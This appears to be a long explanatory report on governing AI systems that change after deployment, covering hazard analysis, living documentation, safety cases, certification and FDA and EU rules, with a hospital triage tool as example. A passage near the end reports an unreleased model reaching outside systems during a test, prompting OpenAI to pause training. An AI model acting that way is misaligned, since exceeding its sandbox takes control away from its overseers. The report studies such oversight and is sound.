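| Someone takes it and creates a hazard | The vendor releases an update that makes scores for infants worse | Test results on stored records | How many infants this hospital treats |
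| It comes too early or too late | The regulator warns hospitals six months after the first serious report | Reports of serious harm from many hospitals | Wrong scores that nurses corrected in time |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The hospital ends second checks on infants after a month without errors | Its own patients' outcomes | The vendor's plan to change the model next week |

These actions can combine to cause harm. Suppose the update makes the tool underrate infants with a fever, but experienced nurses correct most of the scores. Few infants come to harm, so the hospital has nothing to report to the regulator, and the vendor takes the lack of reports as a sign of success. Then the hospital moves several of those nurses to another ward, and more infants come to harm, although the model has not changed. The feedback failed because the nurses' corrections never reached anyone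 who could repair the model.

An analyst could respond by requiring the hospital to send corrected scores to the vendor every month, and the vendor to tell the hospital which patients an update may affect before making it. An alarm on the scores would also help if it reached a controller with the power to respond.

### Why control weakens when nothing breaks

A hospital may adopt good requirements and gradually stop following them. In 1997 the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how this happens. An organisation works within three boundaries. Beyond the first it runs out of money, beyond the second its staff have more work than they can manage, and beyond the third it has an accident. As managers look for savings and workers look for easier ways to do the job, they push the work towards the third boundary, which is the hardest to see. Extra layers of protection can make it even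 harder to see, because when someone skips one check, the others usually catch the error.

Suppose the hospital requires a second nurse to check every triage score, which takes two minutes. With 1,000 patients a week, the checks take about 33 hours, close to a full-time job. Staff first skip them on the busiest nights, then on most nights, and eventually new nurses never learn that the rule exists, although nobody decided to abolish it. Rasmussen doubted that campaigns against shortcuts would work for long, since the pressures remain. He wanted organisations to make the boundary visible and help people learn to cope near it.

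Pressure explains why people cut corners, but not why they come to see doing so as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this in the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Rubber seals in a booster rocket had failed in the cold. Seals had come back damaged from earlier flights, and a few engineers had repeatedly warned against launching below the temperatures the rockets were designed for. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) summarises Vaughan's explanation, the "normalization of deviance", as organisations coming to accept a degraded state as normal when it has no immediate visible consequences.

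A run of successes, such as a vendor's record of trouble-free updates, is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. NASA lost *Challenger* on the 25th shuttle flight. If each of the first 24 flights had carried a 4 percent risk of disaster, the chance of all 24 returning safely would still have been 38 percent.

### Six unlearned lessons

Kroll and colleagues reviewed research on past disasters and drew out six lessons that they think AI developers have yet to learn.

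| Lesson | What goes wrong | Disaster | Similar practice in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | People underestimate a risk, or each know only part of it | *Challenger* | Treating benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives | Growth and deadlines outweigh safety | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers cannot veto a release |
| Permanent rush | People save time by cutting safety work | Chernobyl | Products go out as test versions and become infrastructure |
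| No bad news | Organisations discourage or bury warnings | Silicon Valley Bank | Companies sideline research on harms |
| Safe components do not make a safe system | Parts that work correctly interact dangerously | Chernobyl | Developers leave safety to filters and instructions |
| Kicking the can | Designers pass hard decisions, and the blame, to operators | Uber's self-driving car | A human "in the loop" takes responsibility for the tool's errors |

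Chernobyl illustrates three of these lessons. The Soviet leadership wanted nuclear power stations built fast, and the industry played down their design flaws. In April 1986 the staff of one reactor planned to test whether a slowing turbine could run the cooling pumps until backup generators started. They put the test off for hours because nearby factories needed electricity to meet their production quotas. The delay left the test to a night shift, who did not recognise how dangerous the reactor's condition had become. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the control rods moved into the core as designed, but their graphite tips briefly sped up the nuclear reaction. Because the reactor was already unstable, this helped cause the explosion.

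The International Atomic Energy Agency's revised 1992 report on Chernobyl put much more weight on the reactor's design than its first report had, but it still criticised some of the operators' actions. Kroll and colleagues are therefore too kind to the operators when they write that investigators found neither a failed component nor a departure from procedure. The accident still shows that a system can be unsafe without a failed component, since a shutdown system that can speed up the reaction is dangerous whoever presses the button.

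Silicon Valley Bank's own risk department ran a stress test that showed rising interest rates would hurt the bank. The department then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

All of these cases ended badly, so they cannot show how often a rushed or secretive organisation avoids disaster. They are better evidence of how disasters develop than of how likely one is at a given AI company.

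### The value of maintenance

Engineers often estimate the risk of an accident by multiplying the chances that each safeguard will fail. Kroll and colleagues point out that engineers usually assume proper maintenance when they do this, but organisations undervalue maintenance and leave it out of their risk models.

Suppose the triage tool gives 1 in 100 patients a dangerously low score. The nurse misses 1 in 10 of these errors, and a later check in the waiting room misses 1 in 10 of those that remain. In a department with 52,000 patients a year, about 5 errors a year would go undetected. If nobody retrains the model or the staff and all three rates double, about 42 would go undetected, though none of the new rates would look alarming alone. These estimates assume that the safeguards fail independently, but one short-staffed night can weaken both human checks.

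The US Navy introduced the SUBSAFE programme to keep its submarines' hulls sound. The only submarine it has lost since then is the USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 after the Navy cut safety work from an overhaul to get the vessel back to sea sooner. Cutting that work may have contributed to the sinking, but the cause is still disputed.

Maintenance can also reveal problems early. A technician who repeatedly has to correct the same data feed knows about a growing problem before it shows up in any measure of accuracy. Organisations with unusually good safety records tend to reward maintenance as well as new features, and they investigate small irregularities.

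### What hazard analyses of AI have found

Rismani and colleagues applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to three AI systems. The first was a simple statistical model being developed in the Netherlands to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The second, in Canada, was a program that learns how much insulin an artificial pancreas should release. The third case covered image generators that artists use for storyboards. For the sepsis model, the lead researcher met the developers once and relied mainly on a published paper. For the other two cases, she met two researchers monthly for eight months, interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15.

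The four steps worked for all three systems, with some changes. The hierarchy of controllers was less stable than in a conventional machine. A sepsis alert that doctors may ignore is only advice, but it acts as a controller if the hospital requires them to follow it. A new hospital policy can therefore change the hierarchy without any change to the software. The researchers also added a type of scenario for AI, in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace the safeguards. A common weakness was a lack of feedback between teams. For example, developers may train a model on data that others collected earlier, with no routine way to report problems back to them.

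In *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, Dobbe and Wolters (2024) studied how two Dutch banks managed AI from day to day. They interviewed 11 people at the banks and an outside engineering firm, and 7 from regulators and civil society groups. One bank used models to find suspicious transactions, and the other used a model to choose which customers to email about investing.

At the first bank, data scientists checked each other's code, a separate team validated each model before release, and staff reviewed performance every month. But the validation team did not talk to the analysts who investigated the alerts, and those analysts joined the project only when the model was ready for testing. They found the descriptions of its inputs so technical that they had to write a translation. A later model sent them some alerts with no transactions attached, because nobody had tested it in the software they used.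 The bank's strict rules for releasing models also did not cover changes to the data sources, which another department managed.

Dobbe and Wolters sort such weaknesses into eight dimensions: misspecification, bias and error, interpretation, performative behaviour, adaptation by users, dynamic change, downstream impact and accountability. They offer ten guidelines, such as forming a team from several disciplines at the start, but have not tested them. The interviews took place in a heavily regulated industry, before generative AI became widespread. Less regulated companies may well leave out the people who use a model, since even a bank with this many controls did so.

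A third study looked at what the public can learn from algorithm registers, in which some Dutch cities describe the algorithms they use. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examined one city's entry for Avola, a program that applies the written rules on welfare and advises caseworkers on who is eligible. The eight participants were four city employees, two people from a municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations. Six of them marked up a map of the system, which the researchers then used for an STPA.

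The register showed that the city had assessed Avola's effects on fundamental rights and privacy, but did not include the findings. The researchers obtained the rights assessment and saw no evidence of violations. But under the form's question about how the city measured errors, someone had written that "it is so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

One of the resulting scenarios starts with an out-of-date record that leads Avola to recommend refusing benefits. The caseworker trusts the program because it merely applies the law. The citizen's complaint goes to the caseworker in charge of the case. If nobody looks at complaints together, the city will not notice a pattern or ask the developer for a correction. An ombudsman or a court could step in, but would lack the technical evidence. This scenario is plausible, but de Troya and colleagues did not observe anyone being harmed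 in this way.

The ombudsman's staff had reservations about the maps. Their work starts with a person's troubles, and one of them noted that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" shown. Rismani and colleagues similarly concede that a diagram of control and feedback leaves out much of how people cooperate and influence one another.

### Who may define the problem, object or stop the system?

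Anyone who lists the losses a system should prevent has already decided whose interests count. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue that technical expertise cannot settle whose interests should count. They take the idea of a hard choice from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard choice, the options matter about as much as each other but differ so much in kind that they are neither better, worse nor equal. For example, a hospital may have to choose between a triage tool that shortens the average wait and one that serves patients who speak little English as well as it serves everyone else. The two tools are not exactly equal, because making the first slightly faster would not settle the choice.

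Such choices come up throughout development:

- In defining the problem, developers who consult more people gain legitimacy but find it harder to reach a decision.
- In choosing what the model represents, they may leave out something important or represent it badly.
- In setting its objective, they may meet the specification but build something that works poorly in practice.
- In putting it to use, they decide whether people can leave the system (exit) or change it by speaking up (voice).

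Dobbe and colleagues want the people affected to help define the problem and developers to set up channels for dissent at each stage. An objection is then a sign that the specification may be wrong. If people still disagree, developers should remain open to not building the system. Having a say matters most for people who can't realistically avoid the system, such as someone who arrives at a hospital with chest pain.

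The proposal leaves open who decides when an objection is strong enough. Giving every objector a veto would let one person block a tool that would save lives, but the channel achieves little if nobody has to act on objections. The *Challenger* engineers objected but could not stop the launch. Appointing an official critic may not help much either. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which devil's advocates had limited effect when their dissent was not genuine or when others saw it as a formality.

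They find a more promising arrangement among the teams that keep large websites running. Such a team may agree with management on an "error budget", which limits how long a service may be down, for example 0.1 percent of the time, or 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the budget is used up, the team postpones new features. Managers can often overrule this, but they then face consequences, including a written review. The hospital and vendor could make a similar agreement that if the tool misses more than 2 percent of strokes, the vendor will release nothing except repairs. The advantage is that they agree on the rule before anyone has a deadline to meet. But a website's owner loses money when the site is down, whereas a vendor may lose nothing when a patient waits too long, so the hospital would need to put the rule in its contract.

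### Does STAMP reduce harm or just produce longer lists?

None of these AI studies measured whether harm fell after an analysis. Rismani and colleagues checked the hazards they identified against the literature and with experts, which shows that the hazards are credible but not that anyone removed them. Kroll and colleagues favour STAMP but regard its usefulness for AI as an open question.

One reply is that serious harm is too rare for a small study to detect a difference. If a hospital has 10 serious triage failures a year and an analysis halves the number, the drop of 5 has a standard error of about √(10 + 5) = 3.9, so it could easily be chance. With ten hospitals in each group, there would be 100 failures against 50, a difference of about four standard errors. A test is therefore possible, but it needs many hospitals that use similar tools and count failures in the same way. Until someone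 runs one, researchers could at least report how many of the hazards they found led to a change in the system.

The sociologist Charles Perrow raised a deeper objection in 1984, when he argued that accidents are a normal product of complex systems. Every added safeguard makes a system more complex and may create new ways for it to fail. If the hospital adds a second AI model to check the first, for instance, nurses may check less carefully because they assume the second model will catch any errors. Leveson answers that controls help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system and keep checking them against it. Designing the hazard out is better still. The hospital could let the tool move patients up the queue but never below the place a nurse has given them. A low score then couldn't override a nurse's concern, although moving too many patients up would make others wait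 longer.

STPA's results hold only within the boundary the analysts drew, and a more detailed diagram makes it easier to mistake a completed analysis for a safe system. Different analysts may also find different hazards, so Rismani and colleagues suggest having several people analyze the system separately and compare results. On present evidence, STPA is a good way to find missing feedback and requirements that nobody is responsible for meeting. The claim that it makes AI safer rests on reasoning and on its use in other industries.

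### Does shared responsibility leave nobody answerable?

When safety depends on the whole system, everyone involved can blame someone else. In practice, the blame often falls on the person closest to the accident. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was crossing a road with her bicycle. The automated system had failed to recognise her, but prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues call the driver a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. This does not make the driver innocent, but people who monitor automation tend to lose concentration, and Uber had designed a job that depended on sustained attention.

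"Responsible" can mean several things. Kudina and van de Poel summarise work by Filippo Santoni de Sio and others that identifies four possible responsibility gaps, concerning blame, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. After a missed stroke, the first three concern who deserves blame, who owes the family an explanation and who must answer to the public. Active responsibility concerns who should have been working to prevent the miss. STPA is most useful for this last question because it records who could take which action and what they knew, but it can't be used to determine how much blame, for example, a tired nurse deserves.

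Dobbe and Wolters warn that unclear accountability creates hazards, but that too much emphasis on blame makes professionals less willing to report problems. Organisations with good safety records give many people the duty to watch for danger but specify who makes each decision. In the hospital, anyone could report a suspicious score without fear of punishment, and one named doctor would decide whether to suspend the tool. That doctor would need access to the vendor's test results and the authority to act at night. Otherwise the doctor would be another crumple zone, blamed for failures they could not prevent.

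The same problem could arise among AI agents. If the hospital replaced the triage tool with a team of agents, each might pass on a doubtful score because another was due to check it. The hospital might address this by giving a single agent the task of checking safety. That agent could raise objections, but it could not compensate a patient or answer to a court, so the hospital would still have to name a person who will.

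## Documents and safety arguments that are revised with the system

The doctor who decides whether to suspend the triage tool needs to know what the tool is for, how well it works and what has changed since the hospital approved it. Vendors often supply documents that describe a single version. Researchers have proposed several kinds of document that people revise along with the system, and some of these also include an argument that the system is safe.

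### What model cards leave out

A model card is a short document that developers publish with a model. It describes the model's intended uses, the tests they ran and how the results differ between groups of people. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. Their main example was a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities, and they compared its errors across groups to look for bias by age, gender and race (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, 2023).

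Gilbert and colleagues argue that issuing a new model card with every version would not account for a system shaped by feedback. A card describes a model, so it misses what earlier versions did to the people and data around them. It also leaves out why the designers chose a method, what they expected from it and what evidence would prove them wrong. Customers also often use a model through an interface that stays the same when the developer replaces the model.

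Suppose the card for version 4 of the triage tool reports that it catches 90 percent of urgent patients, and the card for version 5 reports 93 percent. Between the two versions, nurses began typing "collapsed" for anyone who worried them, and the vendor trained and tested version 5 on their notes. The improvement may come from the nurses' habit, and if so, it would disappear at a hospital where nurses write differently. Both cards are accurate, but neither mentions the habit.

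Cards also work poorly for systems with many models. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 used a classifier to judge whether users were sincere or trying to provoke it. That classifier depended on users' ratings, paid testers' ratings and a set of safety classifiers. Mehta and colleagues think that a separate card for each of these models would not help anyone understand why the chatbot failed.

### The six parts of a Reward Report

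Gilbert and colleagues' alternative, the Reward Report, documents what a system is optimising for and what happens as a result. They wrote one for the chatbot BlenderBot 3 with its designers.

| Part | What it covers | BlenderBot 3's report |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and whom to contact | Meta AI; training began in June 2022; no single contact for feedback |
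| Optimisation intent | The goal, the measures that the system learns from, and others that people only watch | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes; the share of messages on unsafe topics |
| Institutional interface | Who has a stake in the system and how they can contest its outputs | Users can vote a reply down or write to the project's code repository |
| Implementation | How the data, rewards and algorithms work | Meta plans to retrain the model on conversations, but gives no timetable |
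| Evaluation | Test results and how far they apply to real use | Paid testers held conversations of 15 messages |
| System maintenance | When to revisit the report, and what has changed | No schedule, no agreed triggers and no updates by January 2023 |

The evaluation section shows why it helps to record doubts alongside results. Users flagged only 1.15 percent of the larger model's replies as off topic, but they gave a thumbs-up to only about 4 percent, so most people were not voting. If only one in ten users who received an off-topic reply flagged it, the true share of off-topic replies would be 11.5 percent. Meta planned to train later versions on this feedback, so underreporting could affect those versions as well as the statistics.

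System maintenance, the part that makes the report a living document, has three elements. One is the reporting cadence, which is how often someone must revisit the report, with a reason for that interval. A hospital might choose every three months because its doctors need that long to review enough cases.

Update triggers are events that require a review sooner than planned. Gilbert and colleagues suggest two kinds: a measure that passes a safety limit, and a demand from a group with the power to call for an audit. The second kind matters for harms that nobody is measuring. For example, an association of interpreters might notice that patients who speak little English are waiting longer.

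The changelog records each update, the reason for it and what people learned. For BlenderBot 3, the report recommends that designers also write down what they expect a planned change to do, so they can later compare the result with the prediction. This takes little effort and makes it harder to claim afterwards that a surprising result was intended.

A useful changelog entry explains what the engineers expected, what happened, why it happened and what they changed. In an invented example, a program advises self-driving cars on a California motorway how to smooth out traffic jams near an exit. It does worse on the road than in simulation, which triggers a technical review. The engineers find that they had simulated too short a stretch of road for jams to form, so they extend the simulated stretch from 500 to 800 metres.

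There is little evidence that anyone has kept such a report up to date through several changes to a real system. The report for BlenderBot 3 listed no updates five months after the chatbot's release, and the entries in the motorway report are hypothetical. The Gilbert team's website offers a template and a guide for contributors, and the team has advertised there for interns to help build out the reports. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* presents the idea to students. These materials show interest in the format, but they don't show that developers use it for products they maintain.

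Mehta and colleagues, including Gilbert, also concede that Reward Reports do not track performance on key measures over time. They suggest sorting users' complaints under standard measures, such as accuracy, fairness and toxicity, and using the results in each revision. Even then, a reader would learn what had changed but would still have to work out whether the system was safe enough to use.

### How a safety case is built and reopened

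A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, note that such cases are common in aviation and nuclear power and explain how they could help companies and governments oversee the most capable AI models. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie the argument to a specific context, so a case for one hospital does not automatically cover another.

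The author of a safety case starts with a main claim and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. For the triage tool, the main claim might be that nurses and the tool together overlook no more than 5 percent of urgent patients. It could rest on four smaller claims, here with invented figures:

- The tool misses 5 percent of urgent patients under 80.
- It misses 20 percent of those aged 80 or over, whose symptoms are often less typical.
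- Nurses correct half of the misses in both groups.
- A fifth of urgent patients are 80 or over.

The argument that connects them is a calculation. If s is the share of urgent patients who are 80 or over, the share overlooked is

½ × [5% × (1 − s) + 20% × s]

With s at a fifth, this comes to 4 percent, so the main claim holds. It would fail if s rose above a third.

When a safety case is revised with the system, someone regularly measures each smaller claim against a limit. If the measurement passes the limit, they reopen that claim and every claim that depends on it. In 2024 Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed a partly automated system of this kind for the most capable AI models, which they called a dynamic safety case. They borrowed the method from self-driving cars, where developers attach measurable indicators to safety claims.

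Now suppose the nearby clinic closes and sends more elderly patients to the hospital. The table shows a typical month.

| | Before | After the clinic closes | With a second nurse for patients aged 80 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients under 80 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Urgent patients aged 80 or over | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Missed by the tool | 16 | 28 | 28 |
| Corrected by nurses | 8 | 14 | 20 |
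| Overlooked | 8 (4.0%) | 14 (5.4%) | 8 (3.1%) |
| Main claim | Holds | Reopened | Holds if the second check works |

The tool and the nurses perform as well as before in each age group. The claim fails because the share of urgent patients aged 80 or over has risen from 20 to 38 percent. The hospital can add a second check, stop using the tool for these patients or withdraw it. It could also raise the limit to 6 percent, but then someone should have to explain in the document why more overlooked patients are now acceptable. The last column assumes that two nurses correct 80 percent of misses among the oldest patients, and the claim should stay open until the hospital has measured this.

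The alarm limits have to allow for chance variation. The jump in the share of older patients is far too large to be chance, so staff could reopen the claim within the first month.

A dynamic safety case can reopen only the claims that someone wrote into it. If nobody considered the nurses' habit of typing "collapsed", no limit in the case will reveal it. Regular measurement therefore doesn't make up for a poor original argument.

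### Safety cases at OpenAI

OpenAI adopted the idea during 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September, said that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with the most advanced models. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants is hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

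OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes how the company has since introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated computing environments called sandboxes. For staff use, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely, and for public release it adds protection against large-scale misuse.

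Reviews at these points make sense because the safety argument has to change even if the model does not. Isolation may be the main reason to consider a model safe during research, and release removes it. Measurements can also change between reviews. OpenAI had earlier judged that its model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the company's risk framework. After further tests, *Path to Astra* concluded on 1 September that the model did reach that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The new rating meant Astra required stronger safeguards.

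In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises to update the document as its processes and legal obligations change. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI formally reviews the document at least every 12 months and must update it sooner after a material change in a model's capabilities or a riskier integration. The regular review and the conditions for earlier updates correspond to the cadence and triggers of a Reward Report. Since Astra's rating changed within weeks, a yearly review can only be a backstop, and most updates will have to come from the triggers.

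### Continuous assurance and independent certification

A hospital that buys the triage tool may not have the time or skill to check the vendor's safety case. Two proposals from 2026 would give it something simpler to rely on.

Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, base their model on computer security, where companies moved from occasional audits to continuous checks of their defences, or security posture. They link a regulation to a claim, then to the risk or policy behind it, a control, evidence that the control works, and an audit. For the triage tool, the claim might be that nurses can overrule any score. The control would be an override button, and the evidence would be a daily automatic test of the button. Software marks each piece of evidence as a pass or a fail and combines the results into ratings for the claim, the system and the whole organisation.

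This could keep up with systems that change daily, but it favours evidence that software can collect. Evidence that a button works, for example, does not show that nurses use it. How the results are combined also matters. If one failed check fails the whole system, false alarms become more common as the number of checks grows. If the rating is instead the share of checks passed, a tool that failed one of its 40 checks would still score 97.5 percent, even if that was its only check on strokes.

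Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose that a body with no ties to the AI industry issue certificates. They compared ten existing schemes, including NIST's framework and the EU's AI Act, and found that none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. Companies could earn the lowest tier of certificate with evidence that many already produce, such as test results and incident records, while higher tiers would require stronger evidence of benefit. For the triage tool, that might mean showing that patients recover better in departments that use it.

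| | Trustworthy AI posture | Independent certification |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Logs and test results, converted to pass or fail | Tests, monitoring and incident records, plus proof of benefit for higher tiers |
| Who checks it | Automated checks, with results passed to auditors | An independent body |
| Main strength | Speed | Independence and attention to outcomes |
| Trials | The developers' own example with Microsoft 365 Copilot | None of the full scheme |

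Neither proposal has had a convincing trial. Lupo and colleagues mapped Australia's AI guardrails to a deployment of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, which shows that someone can fill in the framework for a real product. They also rated the framework "posture-ready" on a benchmark they had designed and used to find gaps in 13 other frameworks. This is little evidence of whether the framework would detect a failing system.

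A Connecticut law signed in June 2026 creates a pilot programme for independent organisations to verify AI systems, which is the nearest thing to a trial of certification. Papakonstantinou and colleagues defend the feasibility of certification by pointing out that leading AI companies already produce most of the evidence. That is a fair defence for the lowest tier, but test results and incident logs seldom show benefit, so the higher tiers would need new studies. Buyers may also ignore certificates, though the team replies that customers made SOC 2, a voluntary security audit, almost compulsory by refusing to buy from companies without it.

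OpenAI is trying independent checks that do not lead to a certificate. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. The pilot has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

The two proposals could work together. A certifier could set the limits and inspect the method, while software collects evidence between visits and suspends the certificate if a result falls outside them. The hospital would then no longer have to rely on a certificate for a version that the vendor replaced months ago.

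### Do living documents turn into paperwork?

Organisations in past disasters had plenty of safety documents, and a critic could expect staff to update living documents while deadlines and budgets still determine decisions. Mehta and colleagues find support for this concern in the environmental impact statements that a 1970 law requires US federal agencies to write. Officials assessed effects piecemeal, and the statements became justifications for projects instead of a way to hold anyone to account. Mehta and colleagues fear that Canada's questionnaire for government algorithms may similarly act as a "bureaucratic rubber stamp", since it uses yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes are very high, but requires little detail about the design.

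Companies also have a reason to be vague. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a firm that documents its system's weaknesses gives useful information to regulators, competitors and people who want to sue it. A risk that the firm recorded but did not fix can do it more damage in court than one it never mentioned. China requires companies to file descriptions of their algorithms. Two researchers read part of the filing for a ranking on the social network Weibo and found it so general that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed the contents.

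The environmental statements were still of some use because agencies had to answer every public comment, which opened their decisions to outsiders. This suggests that a document has more effect when someone outside the organisation can demand a response to it. Responding can take a lot of work, as one project in 2020 drew about 59,000 comments.

*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* separates the quality of a document from confidence in its evidence, because a well-organised text may rest on data that outsiders cannot see. Its checklist also covers how a safety claim affects a decision.

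Showing that a document changed a decision requires dated records of a limit, a plan, a measurement that exceeded the limit, and a departure from the plan. Suppose the triage vendor sets its 5 percent limit in January and in May schedules a launch at three more hospitals for July. In June the figure reaches 5.4 percent, and the vendor postpones the launch. The postponement is good evidence that the limit affected the decision, particularly if the delay cost money. If the vendor instead launches on time and raises the limit to 6 percent, it has changed the document to fit its decision.

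OpenAI's actions in August 2026 are mixed evidence that safety documents matter. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began to rewrite its safety rules after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites an incident of that kind involving the AI company Hugging Face, as well as early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. The incident is weak evidence because a serious incident could prompt a pause even at a company with no written rules. Astra's rating is stronger evidence because OpenAI had defined the level before it had the results. But OpenAI also ran and judged the tests, and nobody can observe what safeguards it would have chosen without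 the framework.

An organisation that has never changed a decision because of its documents may have had no bad results. It can run a drill to test whether the documents would change a decision. The hospital could give its reviewers realistic figures in which one measurement has passed its limit, without telling them it is a test, and see whether anyone moves to suspend the tool. It should stop the drill before any suspension takes effect, so that no patient loses a safeguard.

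## How regulators treat systems that change after approval

The vendor of the triage tool can revise its own documents whenever it likes, but it may need a regulator's approval to sell the tool. That approval covers the product the vendor described and tested, and once the vendor retrains the model, it may be selling a different product. Requiring a new approval for every change would be the simplest rule, but it could leave hospitals using versions with known faults. If a review took five months and the vendor retrained every three, each version would be out of date before any nurse could use it.

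For systems that change after approval, regulators have tried approving some changes in advance, or approving a product in stages and loosening the conditions as evidence comes in. Both approaches are most developed in medicine.

### Approving changes in advance in the United States

In April 2019 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, published a discussion paper that divided algorithms into two kinds. A "locked" algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. AI devices on the market at the time typically used locked algorithms.

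The distinction fits some newer products badly. A language model with fixed parameters may give different answers to the same question because it generates text partly at random. It is therefore not locked under the 2019 definition, although nothing in it has changed. A model that the vendor replaces every quarter is locked on any given day but may be very different after a year.

The paper's more lasting idea was the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer sets out future changes and the regulator approves them along with the device. Without such a plan, manufacturers generally need a new submission each time they significantly modify a device (McDermott Will & Emery, *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*). An early plan, from 2020, covered software that guides people through an ultrasound scan of the heart. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA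 explicit authority to approve these plans. The agency issued draft guidance in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, 2024). The current text dates from 18 August 2025 (Yoo, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, 2025).

Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan has three parts. The last column shows what the triage vendor might write. The figures are invented.

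| Part | What it answers | Triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | What will change? | The parameters, every quarter, using the past year's records. The inputs, the five scores and the patient group (adults) stay the same. |
| Modification protocol | How will the vendor develop, test and release each change? | Test on 1,000 urgent patients, 300 of them aged 80 or over. Release only if the tool catches 90% overall and 85% of the older group. Tell nurses what has changed. |
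| Impact assessment | What good or harm could the change do, and how does the protocol limit the harm? | Newer records match current patients better. The tool may get worse at rare poisonings, so the protocol tests those separately. |

The guidance applies to devices on all three of the FDA's main routes to market: 510(k), for devices similar to one already on sale; De Novo, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk; and premarket approval, for the riskiest. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the vendor can release any version that fits it without a new submission. Other changes may still require one, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. Extending the triage tool from adults to infants would almost certainly need a new submission.

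A plan can permit harm if it lets the vendor compare each version only with the one before. Suppose the protocol allows the share of urgent patients that the tool catches to fall by up to one percentage point with each update. Every quarterly update could pass, and after two years the tool would catch 82 percent of urgent patients instead of 90. In a department with 50 urgent patients a week, it would miss nine of them instead of five. A fixed minimum, such as the 90 percent in the table, prevents this because the vendor must compare every version with the one the FDA approved.

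Most of the more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by 2025 went on sale without a plan. There is little evidence about how devices with plans perform in hospitals. The Toronto study of hospital deaths gives some reason to expect that well-timed updates help, but it simulated updates to one model and did not test a plan that a regulator had approved.

The FDA also sees less of a product once it authorises a plan, because it no longer reviews each version. It relies instead on the vendor's records, which inspectors can examine, and on reports of harm. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but these reports rarely reveal a slow decline. One missed stroke looks like a hard case, and only someone who compares many patients would see that the tool has got worse. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance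 of AI devices in real use, which suggests that it did not yet have a settled method.

### What counts as a new system in the EU

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" means that a fixed model counts too. The Act's rules on change apply mainly to high-risk systems, which include systems for a list of sensitive uses and many products already covered by safety law. The list includes emergency healthcare patient triage systems, so it covers the triage tool.

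Four provisions matter most for a system that changes:

- Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider (here, the vendor) did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment, and that affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. A conformity assessment is the check that a system meets the requirements.
- Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn in use, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.
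- Article 15 requires developers of systems that continue to learn to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to deal with any such feedback loops.
- Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. The effort has to be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

The exemption in Article 43 resembles an FDA plan, but it applies to systems that "continue to learn" after release, and it is unclear whether that includes a triage tool that the vendor retrains in its own offices every quarter. The vendor can still rely on the definition in Article 3, under which a change planned in the first assessment is not a substantial modification. Article 15 has a similar gap, because its rule on outputs that influence later inputs also covers only systems that keep learning. The rule would not apply if nurses started typing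 "collapsed" because of how a fixed model scores patients. The more general duties on accuracy and risk management would have to cover that risk.

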